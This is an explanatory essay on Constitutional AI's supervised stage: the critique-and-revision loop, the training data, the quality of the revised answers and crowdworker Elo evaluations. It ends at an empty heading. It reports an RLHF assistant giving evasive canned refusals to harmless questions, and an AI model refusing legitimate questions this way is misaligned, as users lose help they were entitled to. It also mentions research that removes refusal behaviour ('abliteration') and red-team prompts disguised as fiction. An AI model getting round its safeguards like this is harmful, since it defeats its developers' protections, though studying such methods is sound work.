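# Fine-tuning a language model on self-revised responses before reinforcement learning: effects on behavior and on later training

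## How a model is trained on its own revised answers

Constitutional AI trains a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label which answers are harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People supply a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples, and a language model uses them to judge harm. In the first of two training stages, a model drafts answers to dangerous or offensive requests, criticizes its drafts and rewrites them. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers, which means they continue its training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model produces answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

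The method is known largely for its reinforcement learning stage, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The supervised stage, which fine-tunes the model on its revised responses before any reinforcement learning, is easy to overlook because it is so simple. It is also easy to copy. Bai and colleagues note, as a concern about misuse, that it doesn't require an efficient reinforcement learning system for large models.

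A pre-trained language model has learned to predict the next word across a great deal of text. It can continue a conversation, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant. The usual remedy in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and their choices determine the reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to train an assistant for both helpfulness and harmlessness. On sensitive topics, that assistant often gave a canned refusal without engaging with the subject or giving a reason, and crowdworkers had rewarded such refusals. Constitutional AI was partly an attempt to train an assistant that explains why it declines.

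The process starts with a helpful-only model, which Anthropic trained using only human comparisons of helpfulness. The model follows instructions but has had no training to avoid harm, so it usually complies with dangerous requests.

### Draft, critique, revision

The procedure begins with a red-team prompt, a message written to provoke a harmful answer. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user wants help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the helpful-only model recommends VeryEasyHack, an app the researchers made up. The researchers then append the critique request, a fixed instruction to identify ways in which the model's last response was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model answers that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers then append the revision request, a fixed instruction to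 rewrite the answer without any such content. In the new answer, the model strongly advises against the hacking because it would invade the neighbor's privacy, and adds that it could get the user into legal trouble.

The researchers then discard the draft, the critique, and the requests for the critique and revision, and attach the revised response directly to the user's original question. The result looks like an ordinary exchange in which a user asked for help with a break-in and the assistant declined and explained why. This pair of prompt and revised response is one training example.

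The spliced pair has the same form as the original prompt and draft, so the procedure can be repeated on its own output. Bai and colleagues ran it four times per prompt. In Lambert's notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y^0$ is the draft and $\mathcal{C}$ is the constitution. At each step, the researchers draw a principle $c_i$ from $\mathcal{C}$ and the model rewrites $y^i$ into $y^{i+1}$ according to that principle, which produces a chain $y^0, y^1, \dots, y^n$.

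A "principle" in this stage is a critique request paired with a revision request. There are 16 pairs, many of them near-duplicates about harm in general. A few are more unusual and concern whether the answer would suit young children, sounds like "a sensitive friend or therapist", or contains gender bias. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles ad hoc for research purposes.

Drawing principles at random from such a list can change an answer in odd ways. In another of the paper's examples, about stealing from a grocery store, the model already condemns theft and suggests food banks in its first revision. In the second critique, it calls the answer perfect. By the fourth round, it has evidently been given the principle about children, although nobody had mentioned a child. It objects that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for children, and its final revision no longer mentions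 the law.

The model also sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues fixed this by adding a few worked examples of critiques and revisions to the prompt. They also tried asking for the revision directly, without a critique, but kept critiques for their main models because a written critique may make the model's reasoning more transparent.

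The same loop is still in use, with stricter prompts. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) requires the critique to be structured data with a rationale and a list of required changes, and the revision may use only that critique. Its revision template also requires a short answer that refuses unsafe requests. None of the 16 revision requests from 2022 contains the word "refuse". They instruct the model to remove the harmful content and let it decide what to write instead.

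### The training set

The training data includes 182,831 red-team prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them in an earlier project where crowdworkers tried to bait a model into harmful answers, and a pre-trained model generated the other 140,335 from a few examples. Each prompt has four revisions. Training on these alone would teach a model a lot about declining requests but little about being useful, so Bai and colleagues added 135,296 ordinary requests, all written by people, each with two unrevised answers sampled from the helpful-only model.

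| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Answers to each | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team | 182,831 | 4 revisions | 731,324 | 73% |
| Helpfulness | 135,296 | 2 plain samples | 270,592 | 27% |

These totals assume that every revision goes into the training set, including the early ones. In the method section of their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues describe using revisions "from all revisional steps". They also trained a series of models on revisions up to and including the first, second, third and fourth, which fits this assumption better than using only the final revisions. But in their introduction they describe fine-tuning on the "final revised responses", and Lambert also describes the last revision as the only training target. If only final revisions were used, the red-team share would fall from 73% to about 40%, and most of the training set would be helpfulness data.

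The settings are unremarkable. Training makes one pass over the data (one epoch), at a constant learning rate half that of pre-training, in batches of 1,024 sequences. If each example takes up one sequence, that comes to about 980 updates of the model's weights. The objective is the standard one for supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

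Here $D$ is the training set, $x$ a prompt with any earlier conversation, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ the answer's $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), and $\pi_\theta$ the model with adjustable weights $\theta$. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the answer in turn. The sum includes only the answer's tokens, as in NVIDIA's *Constitutional AI*, a tutorial for reproducing the method on a small open model.

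This formula leaves out the principle, the critique and the draft, so the learner has to produce in one step the kind of answer that the writer produced in three. Nothing in the loss marks the VeryEasyHack answer as bad. Training raises the probability of the revised answer, and the harmful one becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. Training doesn't explicitly compare a better answer with a worse one until the second stage.

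### The writer and the learner

The helpful-only model writes the drafts, critiques and revisions, but the researchers then fine-tune a pre-trained model instead. The abstract of the 2022 paper is unclear about this because it uses the phrase "the original model" for the one being fine-tuned, which a reader would naturally take to mean the model that wrote the drafts. The method section states explicitly that the fine-tuned model starts as a pre-trained one. NVIDIA repeats the abstract's phrase in its overview, but its commands use Mistral-7B-Instruct, the instruction-following version, to write the revisions and load the base Mistral-7B for fine-tuning.

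The answers are "self-revised" in the sense that a helpful-only model rewrote its own drafts, but a different model, a pre-trained one, is then fine-tuned on them. The two are closely related, because Anthropic made its helpful-only models by applying RLHF directly to pre-trained ones.

This fine-tuning produces SL-CAI, which starts from a pre-trained model and so does not inherit the reinforcement learning that made the helpful-only model helpful. It learns to be helpful by imitation, mostly from the 270,592 plain samples. Bai and colleagues say they included these samples to "retain helpfulness as much as possible", though a pre-trained model has little of an assistant's helpfulness to retain. If SL-CAI proves less helpful than the helpful-only model, that would not show that training on revisions makes a helpful model less helpful. The two models were trained differently, and nobody trained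 an already helpful model on the revisions.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. Data are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained and off-policy if they are sampled from any other model. By this definition, the revisions are off-policy for the pre-trained model being fine-tuned, even if their style resembles that of its own responses, though "off-policy" is also used more loosely in this setting.

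### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

The second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), works like RLHF except that a model makes the comparisons about harm. SL-CAI generates two responses to each red-team prompt. A feedback model, usually a plain pre-trained one, receives the conversation, the two responses labeled A and B, and a principle from a separate list of 16. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, favoring what a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to say. The probabilities the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" become the label, which therefore preserves how close the choice was. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced human judgment only for harm. They trained a preference model on this mixture, then used its scores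 as the reward to train SL-CAI further, producing RL-CAI.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines a preference model as a language model that has learned from comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If response A scores $r_A$ and response B scores $r_B$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is $1/(1+e^{\,r_B-r_A})$, so if A scores one point higher, the judge should prefer it about 73% of the time. Elo scores, which Anthropic computes from crowdworkers' choices between models, work the same way on a different scale, with one point of preference score equal to about 174 Elo points.

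Reinforcement learning against such a score can drift into strange text that happens to score well. A common safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Anthropic reused the training settings of its earlier RLHF work, where Bai and colleagues give the total reward as

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

with $r_{\text{PM}}$ the preference model's score, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution over responses lies from another. It is the average, over responses sampled from $\pi$, of how much more likely (in logarithms) each response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$. Suppose a policy meets some prompt with a reasoned refusal 10% of the time and with compliance 90% of the time, and training reverses those odds. If these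 were the only two possible responses, the new policy would lie about 1.76 nats from the old one.

With $\lambda = 0.001$ and divergences that typically stayed below 100 nats, the penalty lowered the policy's reward by less than 0.1 points, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% preference. Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have done without it. The starting policy therefore matters mainly as the point where RL begins, and much less as a limit on how far the policy can move. RL-CAI starts from SL-CAI, which also generates the response pairs. Bai and colleagues suspected that using one model for both would help, because the preference model would then have been trained on text similar to what the policy produces early in RL.

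The supervised stage is optional. Kundu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did without it a year later, starting their constitutional runs from a partly trained helpful-only model. The two-step order is still used, however. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an open model, gpt-oss-20b, answers questions with a constitution among its instructions. A filter, used in place of revision, keeps the answers that comply, and fine-tuning then uses those answers without the instructions. This is context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the instructions as a model behaves with them. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning follow, with another model checking each answer against the constitution. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its own approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023, but that Claude still uses its constitution to produce both responses and rankings of responses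 as training data.

### Two claims

Bai and colleagues make two claims about the supervised stage. The first, about behavior, is that fine-tuning on revisions "significantly improves the initial model" before any reinforcement learning. They tested this with preference-model scores for the revised text and crowdworkers' comparisons of the trained models.

The second is about what comes afterwards, and they call it the main purpose. By shifting the model's responses in advance, the supervised stage is supposed to reduce the need for exploration in reinforcement learning and shorten the training. Exploration here means stumbling on good responses by sampling. A reward can only reinforce what the policy actually produces, so a policy that almost never declines with reasons gives it almost nothing to work on. (Too little variety does similar damage. Under entropy collapse, a policy's samples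 become so alike that the reward has little to choose between.)

The argument is plausible, but the 2022 experiments do not test it separately, because the starting policy and the reward changed together. Every constitutional run started from SL-CAI and every human-feedback run from a pre-trained model. Anthropic's earlier RLHF models offer a slight hint against the argument. They started from a context-distilled model, but Bai and colleagues dropped that step because they saw little benefit from it compared with reinforcement learning. Context distillation is milder than fine-tuning on 731,324 revisions, so this does not refute the second claim, but the claim still needs its own evidence.

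## How much safer the revised answers are than the first drafts

Anyone who runs the critique-and-revision loop can check how safe the revised responses are before training a model on them. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate these responses, so if a fifth of them still explain how to commit a crime, a model that copies them faithfully will do so about as often. The quality of the revisions therefore roughly limits how harmless the supervised stage can make a model, but it doesn't determine how close the model gets to that limit.

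### Four rounds of revision in 2022

Bai and colleagues scored the helpful-only models' first drafts and each of the four revisions on a set of red-team prompts. They used three preference models with 52 billion parameters each, the size of their largest assistants. One was trained on comparisons about harm, one on comparisons about helpfulness, and one on both. Humans made all the comparisons, so the scoring used no AI feedback.

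The harmlessness score rose with every revision, and so did the score from the mixed judge. The pure helpfulness score fell.

The rise is steady, but in the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes improved the answer further, but those improvements were harder to notice by reading.

The grocery-theft example follows this pattern. The first draft advises shoplifting when the store is busy, taking candy, gum or batteries, and avoiding anything with a security tag. The first revision removes all of this advice, leaving nothing dangerous for the remaining three rounds to fix.

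In the second round, the model changes "against the law" to "illegal" and adds that the assistance could help cover the cost of groceries. Its third critique is that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which the answer's first sentence already does. The third revision adds that theft harms other people and the thief, and ends with a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth, written for young children, omits both the plea and any mention of the law. This last version doesn't seem safer than the first revision, and an adult might find it less informative. If all four revisions went into the training set, it contained four paraphrases of the same refusal.

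In later experiments, most of the improvement came from the first round of revision. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-7B cut its toxicity score from 0.573 to 0.191 in the first round of self-correction, then only to 0.167, 0.156 and 0.154 in the next three. The first round accounted for 91% of the total drop. In *Reflect* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar loop on GPT-4.1-mini with twelve deliberately unusual principles. The model's first answers, written with the principles already in view, violated a given principle 7.7% of the time. One cycle of critique and revision lowered this to 1.8%. Further cycles lowered it to 1.4% but used nearly three times as many tokens.

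Later rounds of revision can still help on some tasks. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024), models reached their best results on multiple-choice tests of bias in the first round, but kept improving for several rounds when the task was to write text. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that the gains eventually level off because the repeated instructions activate moral concepts inside the model, which makes it less uncertain, and the answers stop changing once those concepts stabilize.

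Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores become less calibrated at higher values. A one-point lead should mean that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, but near the top of the scale the preference may be much weaker, so people might not notice the gain from the third revision to the fourth.

The way Anthropic collected its comparisons about harm makes this more likely. Bai and colleagues' earlier RLHF paper describes how crowdworkers picked the *more* harmful of two responses at each turn, so the conversations got progressively worse. The researchers thought such data explored bad behavior thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior. A judge trained on it should easily tell a shoplifting manual from a refusal. But the data presumably offers much less basis for ranking two decent refusals, which is most of what judging the later revisions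 involves.

The same earlier paper also found that reinforcement learning can inflate a policy's scores. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, that model began to score the policy higher than the other model did, because the policy had overfitted to it. This concern applies only partly to the revisions. They were not optimized against a preference model in this way, so their scores should be less inflated than a policy's would be late in reinforcement learning.

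### Why the helpfulness score falls

The falling helpfulness score is not a drawback here, as it would be for ordinary requests, because all the prompts were red-team prompts. The helpfulness judge was trained on conversations in which people wanted help with everyday text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest answer. By that standard, the shoplifting tips are more helpful than the food-bank answer because they do what the user wanted.

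Bai and colleagues had already found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly. A preference model they trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on comparisons about the other, meaning it tended to pick the wrong answer. On prompts where the two conflict, then, a lower helpfulness score is largely a second sign that the model has stopped complying.

Responses to the helpfulness prompts were never revised, so that part of the training text is exactly as helpful as the model that wrote it. If SL-CAI is worse than that model at an ordinary request, such as drafting a letter, the loss must have come from training.

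The score could also fall because a revision removed useful, harmless information along with the dangerous part, or refused outright where advice was possible. The score doesn't distinguish these cases from a well-judged refusal. The only evidence on this point from 2022 is the researchers' own reading of samples, in which the revisions were rarely evasive.

### How much the critiques and principles matter

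Bai and colleagues found that small models wrote clearly more harmless revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models, the critique made almost no difference, although revisions with one always scored slightly higher.

The 52B model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, such as the complaint about illegality in the grocery example. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first drafts. Drawing from a longer list of principles had little effect on the harmlessness score, but the researchers valued the longer list because it made the revisions more varied, which they expected to help exploration in reinforcement learning.

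These results may mean that a large model can already recognize what is wrong with a shoplifting manual, and that nearly any request to fix it is enough. The list of principles gives this reading some indirect support. By a rough count, four of its 16 pairs never mention harm in general, ethics or crime, and deal instead with insensitive or prejudiced remarks, suitability for children, empathy, and misogyny.

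If the model draws the misogyny pair for the first draft about grocery theft, it is told to make "the strongest argument you can" that something in the answer was misogynistic, then to write a new response without "any trace of misogyny or gender bias". The draft contains neither, so a model that follows these instructions literally will make a strained remark about gender and then repeat the shoplifting tips. The loop has worked as designed, but the resulting example still trains the model to give advice on theft. Bai and colleagues describe no filter that would catch it.

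With random draws, about one red-team prompt in four, or roughly 46,000, got one of these narrow pairs for its first revision. Only one in 256, or about 700, would have drawn narrow pairs in all four rounds. The later rounds therefore give answers that were first revised under an irrelevant principle a second chance, which the grocery example doesn't show. This protection is weaker if the training set includes the early revisions, because it then includes the ones made under irrelevant principles.

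But if the 52B model had followed narrow principles literally, a good share of its first revisions would have stayed harmful. Bai and colleagues report that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Their model must usually have fixed the obvious problem whatever principle it drew. (The worked examples in the prompt may have helped.)

Small models seem to depend much more on the guidance. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) tested two groups of three open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters per model, on HarmBench, a benchmark of requests for harmful help. They compared single answers with two kinds of repeated revision, one without guidance and one with critiques based on randomly drawn constitutional rules. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labeled the answers, and the error rates include those from every round.

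| Unsafe answers | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, HarmBench | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Unguided revision, HarmBench | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Critique with rules, HarmBench | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Single answer, CoSafe | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Unguided revision, CoSafe | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Critique with rules, CoSafe | 8.1% | 11.2% |

On HarmBench, asking the model to review its answer without giving it rules reduced the share of unsafe answers by 6 or 7 percentage points, while critique with rules reduced it by 23 and 36 points. On CoSafe, a set of conversations that approach unsafe topics indirectly, few of the unrevised answers were unsafe, and critique with rules slightly increased the unsafe share overall. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share rose from 5.5% to 13.1%.

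Bell and colleagues saw a smaller version of this effect in *Reflect*. When they used the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which GPT-4.1-mini already followed almost perfectly, one revision cycle raised violations from 0.27% to 0.60%. Both rates are tiny, but the increase makes sense because revision can fix little in a good answer and may make it worse. The 2022 loop mostly avoided this risk in its first round because the helpful-only model's drafts were usually bad, but by the second round most drafts were good.

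### The same loop on newer models

Delage, Canu and colleagues (*Statutory AI*, 2026) ran four rounds of the 2022 loop on three newer models, without any fine-tuning. They used 1,000 adversarial prompts with a disguised purpose, because blunt requests, such as asking for ways to poison someone, no longer worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried one round of their own method, which sorts each request into one of five criminal themes and supplies the matching articles of the French penal code for the critique. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer was harmful. The table lists GPT-5's figure first.

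| Model | Harmful at first | After four constitutional rounds | After one law-based round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% / 66.3% | 14.5% / 19.2% | 3.6% / 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% / 94.1% | 29.5% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 30.3% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% / 66.0% | 14.9% / 19.2% | 5.0% / 6.8% |

The constitutional loop cut the share of harmful answers by more than 40 percentage points in every case, but the revisions still contained a lot of harmful text for a training set. GPT-5 rated nearly three in ten of Mistral 7B's final revisions as harmful, and Gemini rated more than four in ten. The prompts were harder than those used in 2022, so these rates are weak evidence of how much harm remained in Anthropic's revisions. They do suggest that the ability of the model writing the revisions matters, which is relevant to the noise in revisions by small open models.

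The law-based method's lead may well come partly from relevance, since it never applies a principle about misogyny to a case of theft. But the revision instruction is also much stricter than any from 2022. It rules out anything that could encourage harm, "even in a fictional or creative context", and prompts of this sort often disguise harmful requests as fiction. Delage and colleagues didn't test the strict instruction with random principles, so their results don't show how much of the lead comes from each.

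The experiment also doesn't establish that the safer answers stayed useful. The judges were told to mark down revisions that became purely evasive or lost their relevance. But for every model, method and judge, the share of revisions that passed and the share still harmful add up to exactly 100%, so the results show no effect of that instruction.

These three models had some safety training, whereas Anthropic's helpful-only model had none. To get closer to the original setting, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, applied "abliteration" to four instruction-following models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Abliteration suppresses refusals by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations. Each model then answered 90 HarmBench prompts, criticized its answers and revised them once.

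Only the two models built on Meta's Llama improved clearly. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less. One of the Llama models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers, produced no harmful revisions in several of the six categories. Each category had only 15 prompts, so one answer changes the rate by almost 7 points, and a rate of zero is weaker evidence than it seems.

The failures took two forms. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 mostly failed to identify the harm in the critique, and some critiques even included suggestions for improving the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but kept the dangerous content and put warnings around it. The second kind of failure may be worse as training data, because it looks like a careful answer and a model that imitates it will learn to give a disclaimer and then the instructions.

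Abliteration damaged the Gemma and Qwen models more than the Llama models, and it is a more likely cause of their poor self-criticism than the model family. On a test of commonsense morality, Qwen2.5 fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Llama 3.1 lost less than a percentage point. Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, though it could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice format. Asad and colleagues tested newer Gemma and Qwen models with their safety training intact, and critique with rules reduced their unsafe rates from above 40% to about 8%, although the model versions and prompts were different. Anthropic did not have this problem because it had no refusal training to remove.

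Training a model to revise can also produce better answers than prompting alone. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to criticize and revise their own answers. The models learned first from worked examples written largely by GPT-4.1, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded revisions for being better than the drafts. On principles the models had not met in training, an AI judge preferred the trained models' answers to those from prompted critique and revision in 67% to 87% of comparisons. The model that wrote Anthropic's revisions in 2022 had only its general training in following instructions and a few worked examples in the prompt.

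## What human raters found in the models trained on revisions

The revised responses were much safer than the first drafts, but a model trained on them may copy them badly, or may learn their refusals and become worse at ordinary tasks. Bai and colleagues tested for both problems by having crowdworkers talk to the trained models.

A worker wrote a message, two models each replied, and the worker picked the better reply. The conversation continued from that reply, with a new choice at every turn. In the helpfulness tests, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness tests, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the less harmful one. The researchers collected 10,274 judgments of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness on 24 snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training.

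The snapshots came from the helpful-only model, SL-CAI, two versions of RL-CAI, and an "HH" (helpful and harmless) model, whose RLHF reward included human comparisons about harm. In one version of RL-CAI, the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing between two responses, a technique called chain of thought.

### From choices to Elo scores

Elo scores come from chess. They turn a record of wins and losses into one number per player, or here per model. If models A and B have scores $E_A$ and $E_B$, the predicted probability that a worker prefers A is

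$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning a comparison. A model that leads by 100 points wins about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 200 points wins about 76%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change these win rates.

The researchers found the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For two models with $N_A$ and $N_B$ wins, the method in the earlier RLHF paper by Bai and colleagues amounts to maximizing

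$$N_A \log P(A \text{ beats } B) + N_B \log P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons, this sum is largest when the predicted probability for A is also 64%, which corresponds to a 100-point lead. With many models, the fit adds these terms for every pair that workers compared.

The procedure drops any comparison in which the worker was unsure, which makes gaps look larger. Suppose workers prefer A in 48 cases out of 100, prefer B in 27 and can't decide in 25. Dropping the undecided cases raises A's share from 48% to 64%, which gives it a lead of 100 Elo points.

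Scoring all models on a single scale is also a simplification. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, Elo predicts that A beats C 91% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected real preferences to be weaker than such predictions.

Then there is plain noise. If every snapshot took part equally often, each one appeared in about 680 judgments of harmlessness. Its win rate would have a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points, or 13 Elo points, and somewhat more in practice because several judgments come from the same conversation. A gap of 10 points therefore means very little here, while a gap of 100 is hard to explain as luck. Individual judgments were noisy too, at least in the earlier project, where crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. (For a later test set about harm, Kundu and colleagues used only comparisons on which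 four independent crowdworkers agreed.)

### Where SL-CAI came out

Human raters found SL-CAI more helpful and more harmless than a plain pre-trained model, as Bai and colleagues expected. It was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the HH model, and less helpful than either. RL-CAI was clearly more harmless than SL-CAI.

*Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate scores that can be used to estimate the size of these gaps. The scores are read from the plots and cover three of the models with 52 billion parameters. SL-CAI isn't one of them, but the 2022 paper sets SL-CAI to zero in its plots of training, and the summary's scores seem to use the same zero. The table assumes that they do. Its percentages are the win rates that the Elo formula predicts for SL-CAI against each of the other models.

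| Model (52B) | Helpfulness, approx. | SL-CAI would win | Harmlessness, approx. | SL-CAI would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL-CAI | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Helpful-only RLHF | 145 | 30% | −50 | 57% |
| HH RLHF | 100 | 36% | 0 | 50% |
| RL-CAI | 110 | 35% | 120 | 33% |

The pre-trained model lies below zero in both columns.

SL-CAI and the HH model are equal on harmlessness in the readings, but according to the paper's text the HH model is more harmless. The discrepancy may come from rounding or from the choice of snapshot, because the HH model's harmlessness score fell late in training. Either way, the difference in harmlessness seems small. The HH model's lead on helpfulness is large, and workers would prefer its reply nearly two times out of three.

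The supervised stage alone did not beat ordinary RLHF on either measure, but it saved labor because nobody had to label harmful answers for it.

SL-CAI won only 57% of harmlessness comparisons against the helpful-only model, a surprisingly small lead given that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm from that model's drafts. SL-CAI may have learned the revisions imperfectly, but the test itself probably narrows the gap too. Workers who try to provoke a model often fail, and when both replies are harmless they have to choose on other grounds, such as which is more thoughtful. The helpful-only model has an advantage there because it writes better.

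### Whether the revisions cost helpfulness

The helpful-only model was trained with reinforcement learning and SL-CAI was not, so the 145-point gap in helpfulness between them may not be due only to training for harmlessness.

A control model would separate the two effects. Take the same pre-trained model and fine-tune it in the same way on the 270,592 plain helpful answers, without any revisions. Call it the imitation control. The gap in helpfulness then splits into two parts:

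$$E_{\text{helpful-only}} - E_{\text{SL-CAI}} = \underbrace{\left(E_{\text{helpful-only}} - E_{\text{control}}\right)}_{\text{loss from imitating}} + \underbrace{\left(E_{\text{control}} - E_{\text{SL-CAI}}\right)}_{\text{loss from the revisions}}$$

Only the last bracket should be called a "helpfulness cost". Bai and colleagues measured only the sum of the brackets, about 145 points, and did not train a control that would isolate the last one. The last bracket could therefore be most of the 145 points, close to zero, or even negative if practice on reasoned refusals made the model better at conversation.

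Perfect imitation would bring the first bracket to zero, since a model that reproduced the helpful-only model's distribution of answers would be exactly as helpful. Training on two samples per prompt for one pass over the data is unlikely to achieve that. The reinforcement learning runs also had about four and a half times as many helpfulness prompts, because they all drew on the same pool, which contained SL-CAI's 135,296 and another 474,300 written by a model.

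The experiment also leaves open how much helpfulness a developer would lose by fine-tuning an already helpful model on revisions.

The other models in the table give a rough idea of what to expect. The HH and helpful-only models both started from a pre-trained model and trained on the same prompts with the same settings, so the difference lies in the preference model. Adding human comparisons about harm lowered the HH model's helpfulness by about 45 points. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models* suggests that the helpful-only model scored higher because it gave more help with harmful requests. This may be part of the reason, but workers judged helpfulness in separate conversations about ordinary tasks, where such requests should be rare. A simpler explanation is that the HH model was trained for two goals instead of one.

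RL-CAI is more informative about the revisions because it started from SL-CAI. It finished about 35 points below the helpful-only model, closing about 110 points of SL-CAI's 145-point deficit. Its reward included human judgments of helpfulness, which favored recovery, but recovery should have been harder if the revisions had done deep damage. My best guess from these numbers is that most of SL-CAI's deficit came from the lack of reinforcement learning, and that the revisions caused a smaller part, if any.

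### The rule against evasive answers

Workers in the harmlessness tests were told that when two replies were similarly harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the request and explained the problem over one that was evasive. In Anthropic's earlier tests, workers just picked the more harmless reply.

The new rule put the HH model at a disadvantage. Its preference model was trained on the earlier data, which probably rewarded evasive answers, and the new workers marked the HH model down for giving them. One of the paper's sample questions is why prisons are full of Black and Brown people. The HH model answered, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content", while RL-CAI discussed racial bias in policing and sentencing. Both answers are harmless, so under the new rule workers should prefer RL-CAI's.

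The rule should also help the helpful-only model on questions of this kind, because that model tends to answer what people ask. Bai and colleagues think this is why the helpful-only and HH models scored much closer in harmlessness than in their earlier paper. They had also switched from MTurk and Upwork workers to Surge AI's, so the instruction was not the only difference between the two evaluations.

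The instruction makes SL-CAI look better against the HH model than it would if raters had judged harm alone. SL-CAI was trained on revisions that were rarely evasive, so the instruction should have helped it and hurt the HH model. Even so, raters did not prefer SL-CAI to the HH model. Under the old instruction, they would probably have shown a clear preference for the HH model.

It is harder to say how evasive SL-CAI was. The phrase "virtually never evasive" describes RL-CAI, and the printed samples do not include SL-CAI. They show one answer each from the HH model and the chain-of-thought version of RL-CAI to 16 prompts. By a simple count, the HH model refused outright on seven, including a question about the best career path for a woman. It answered an eighth, a nonsense question about eating socks after meditating, by saying it had not quite understood. RL-CAI gave a real answer to all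 16. SL-CAI was probably similar, since it was RL-CAI's starting policy, but that is an inference from its training data.

### A measure of harm without comparisons

Bai and colleagues also scored each model's harmfulness on an absolute scale, without comparing it to another model. In an earlier red-teaming project, workers had tried to get a single model to respond harmfully, then rated their own success from 0 to 4, with 4 the most harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict this rating from the whole conversation, with a squared-error loss. They then scored each model by sampling 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked red-team prompts from outside the training data and averaging the predicted ratings.

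The helpful-only model became more harmful during reinforcement learning, while the HH model and both versions of RL-CAI became steadily less harmful. RL-CAI starts from SL-CAI, so the supervised stage had left some harmful behavior that reinforcement learning then reduced, which agrees with the workers' choices.

Late in the HH model's training, its harmlessness Elo fell, which suggests it was becoming more harmful, but its predicted harmfulness on the 0-to-4 scale kept falling too. Bai and colleagues suspected that the model was becoming more evasive. That would explain the conflict, because a flat refusal counts as a failed attack on the 0-to-4 scale but loses to a reasoned refusal in the comparisons used to calculate Elo. The helpful-only model got worse on both measures late in training, as one would expect of a model that grows more willing to help with anything.

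The large number of responses makes the averages precise for these 64 prompts, but the prompts may not be representative. Bai and colleagues also warn that workers may have used the scale differently from one another, so the absolute scores may be poorly calibrated and are less reliable than the direction of each curve.

### What the training curves show about efficiency

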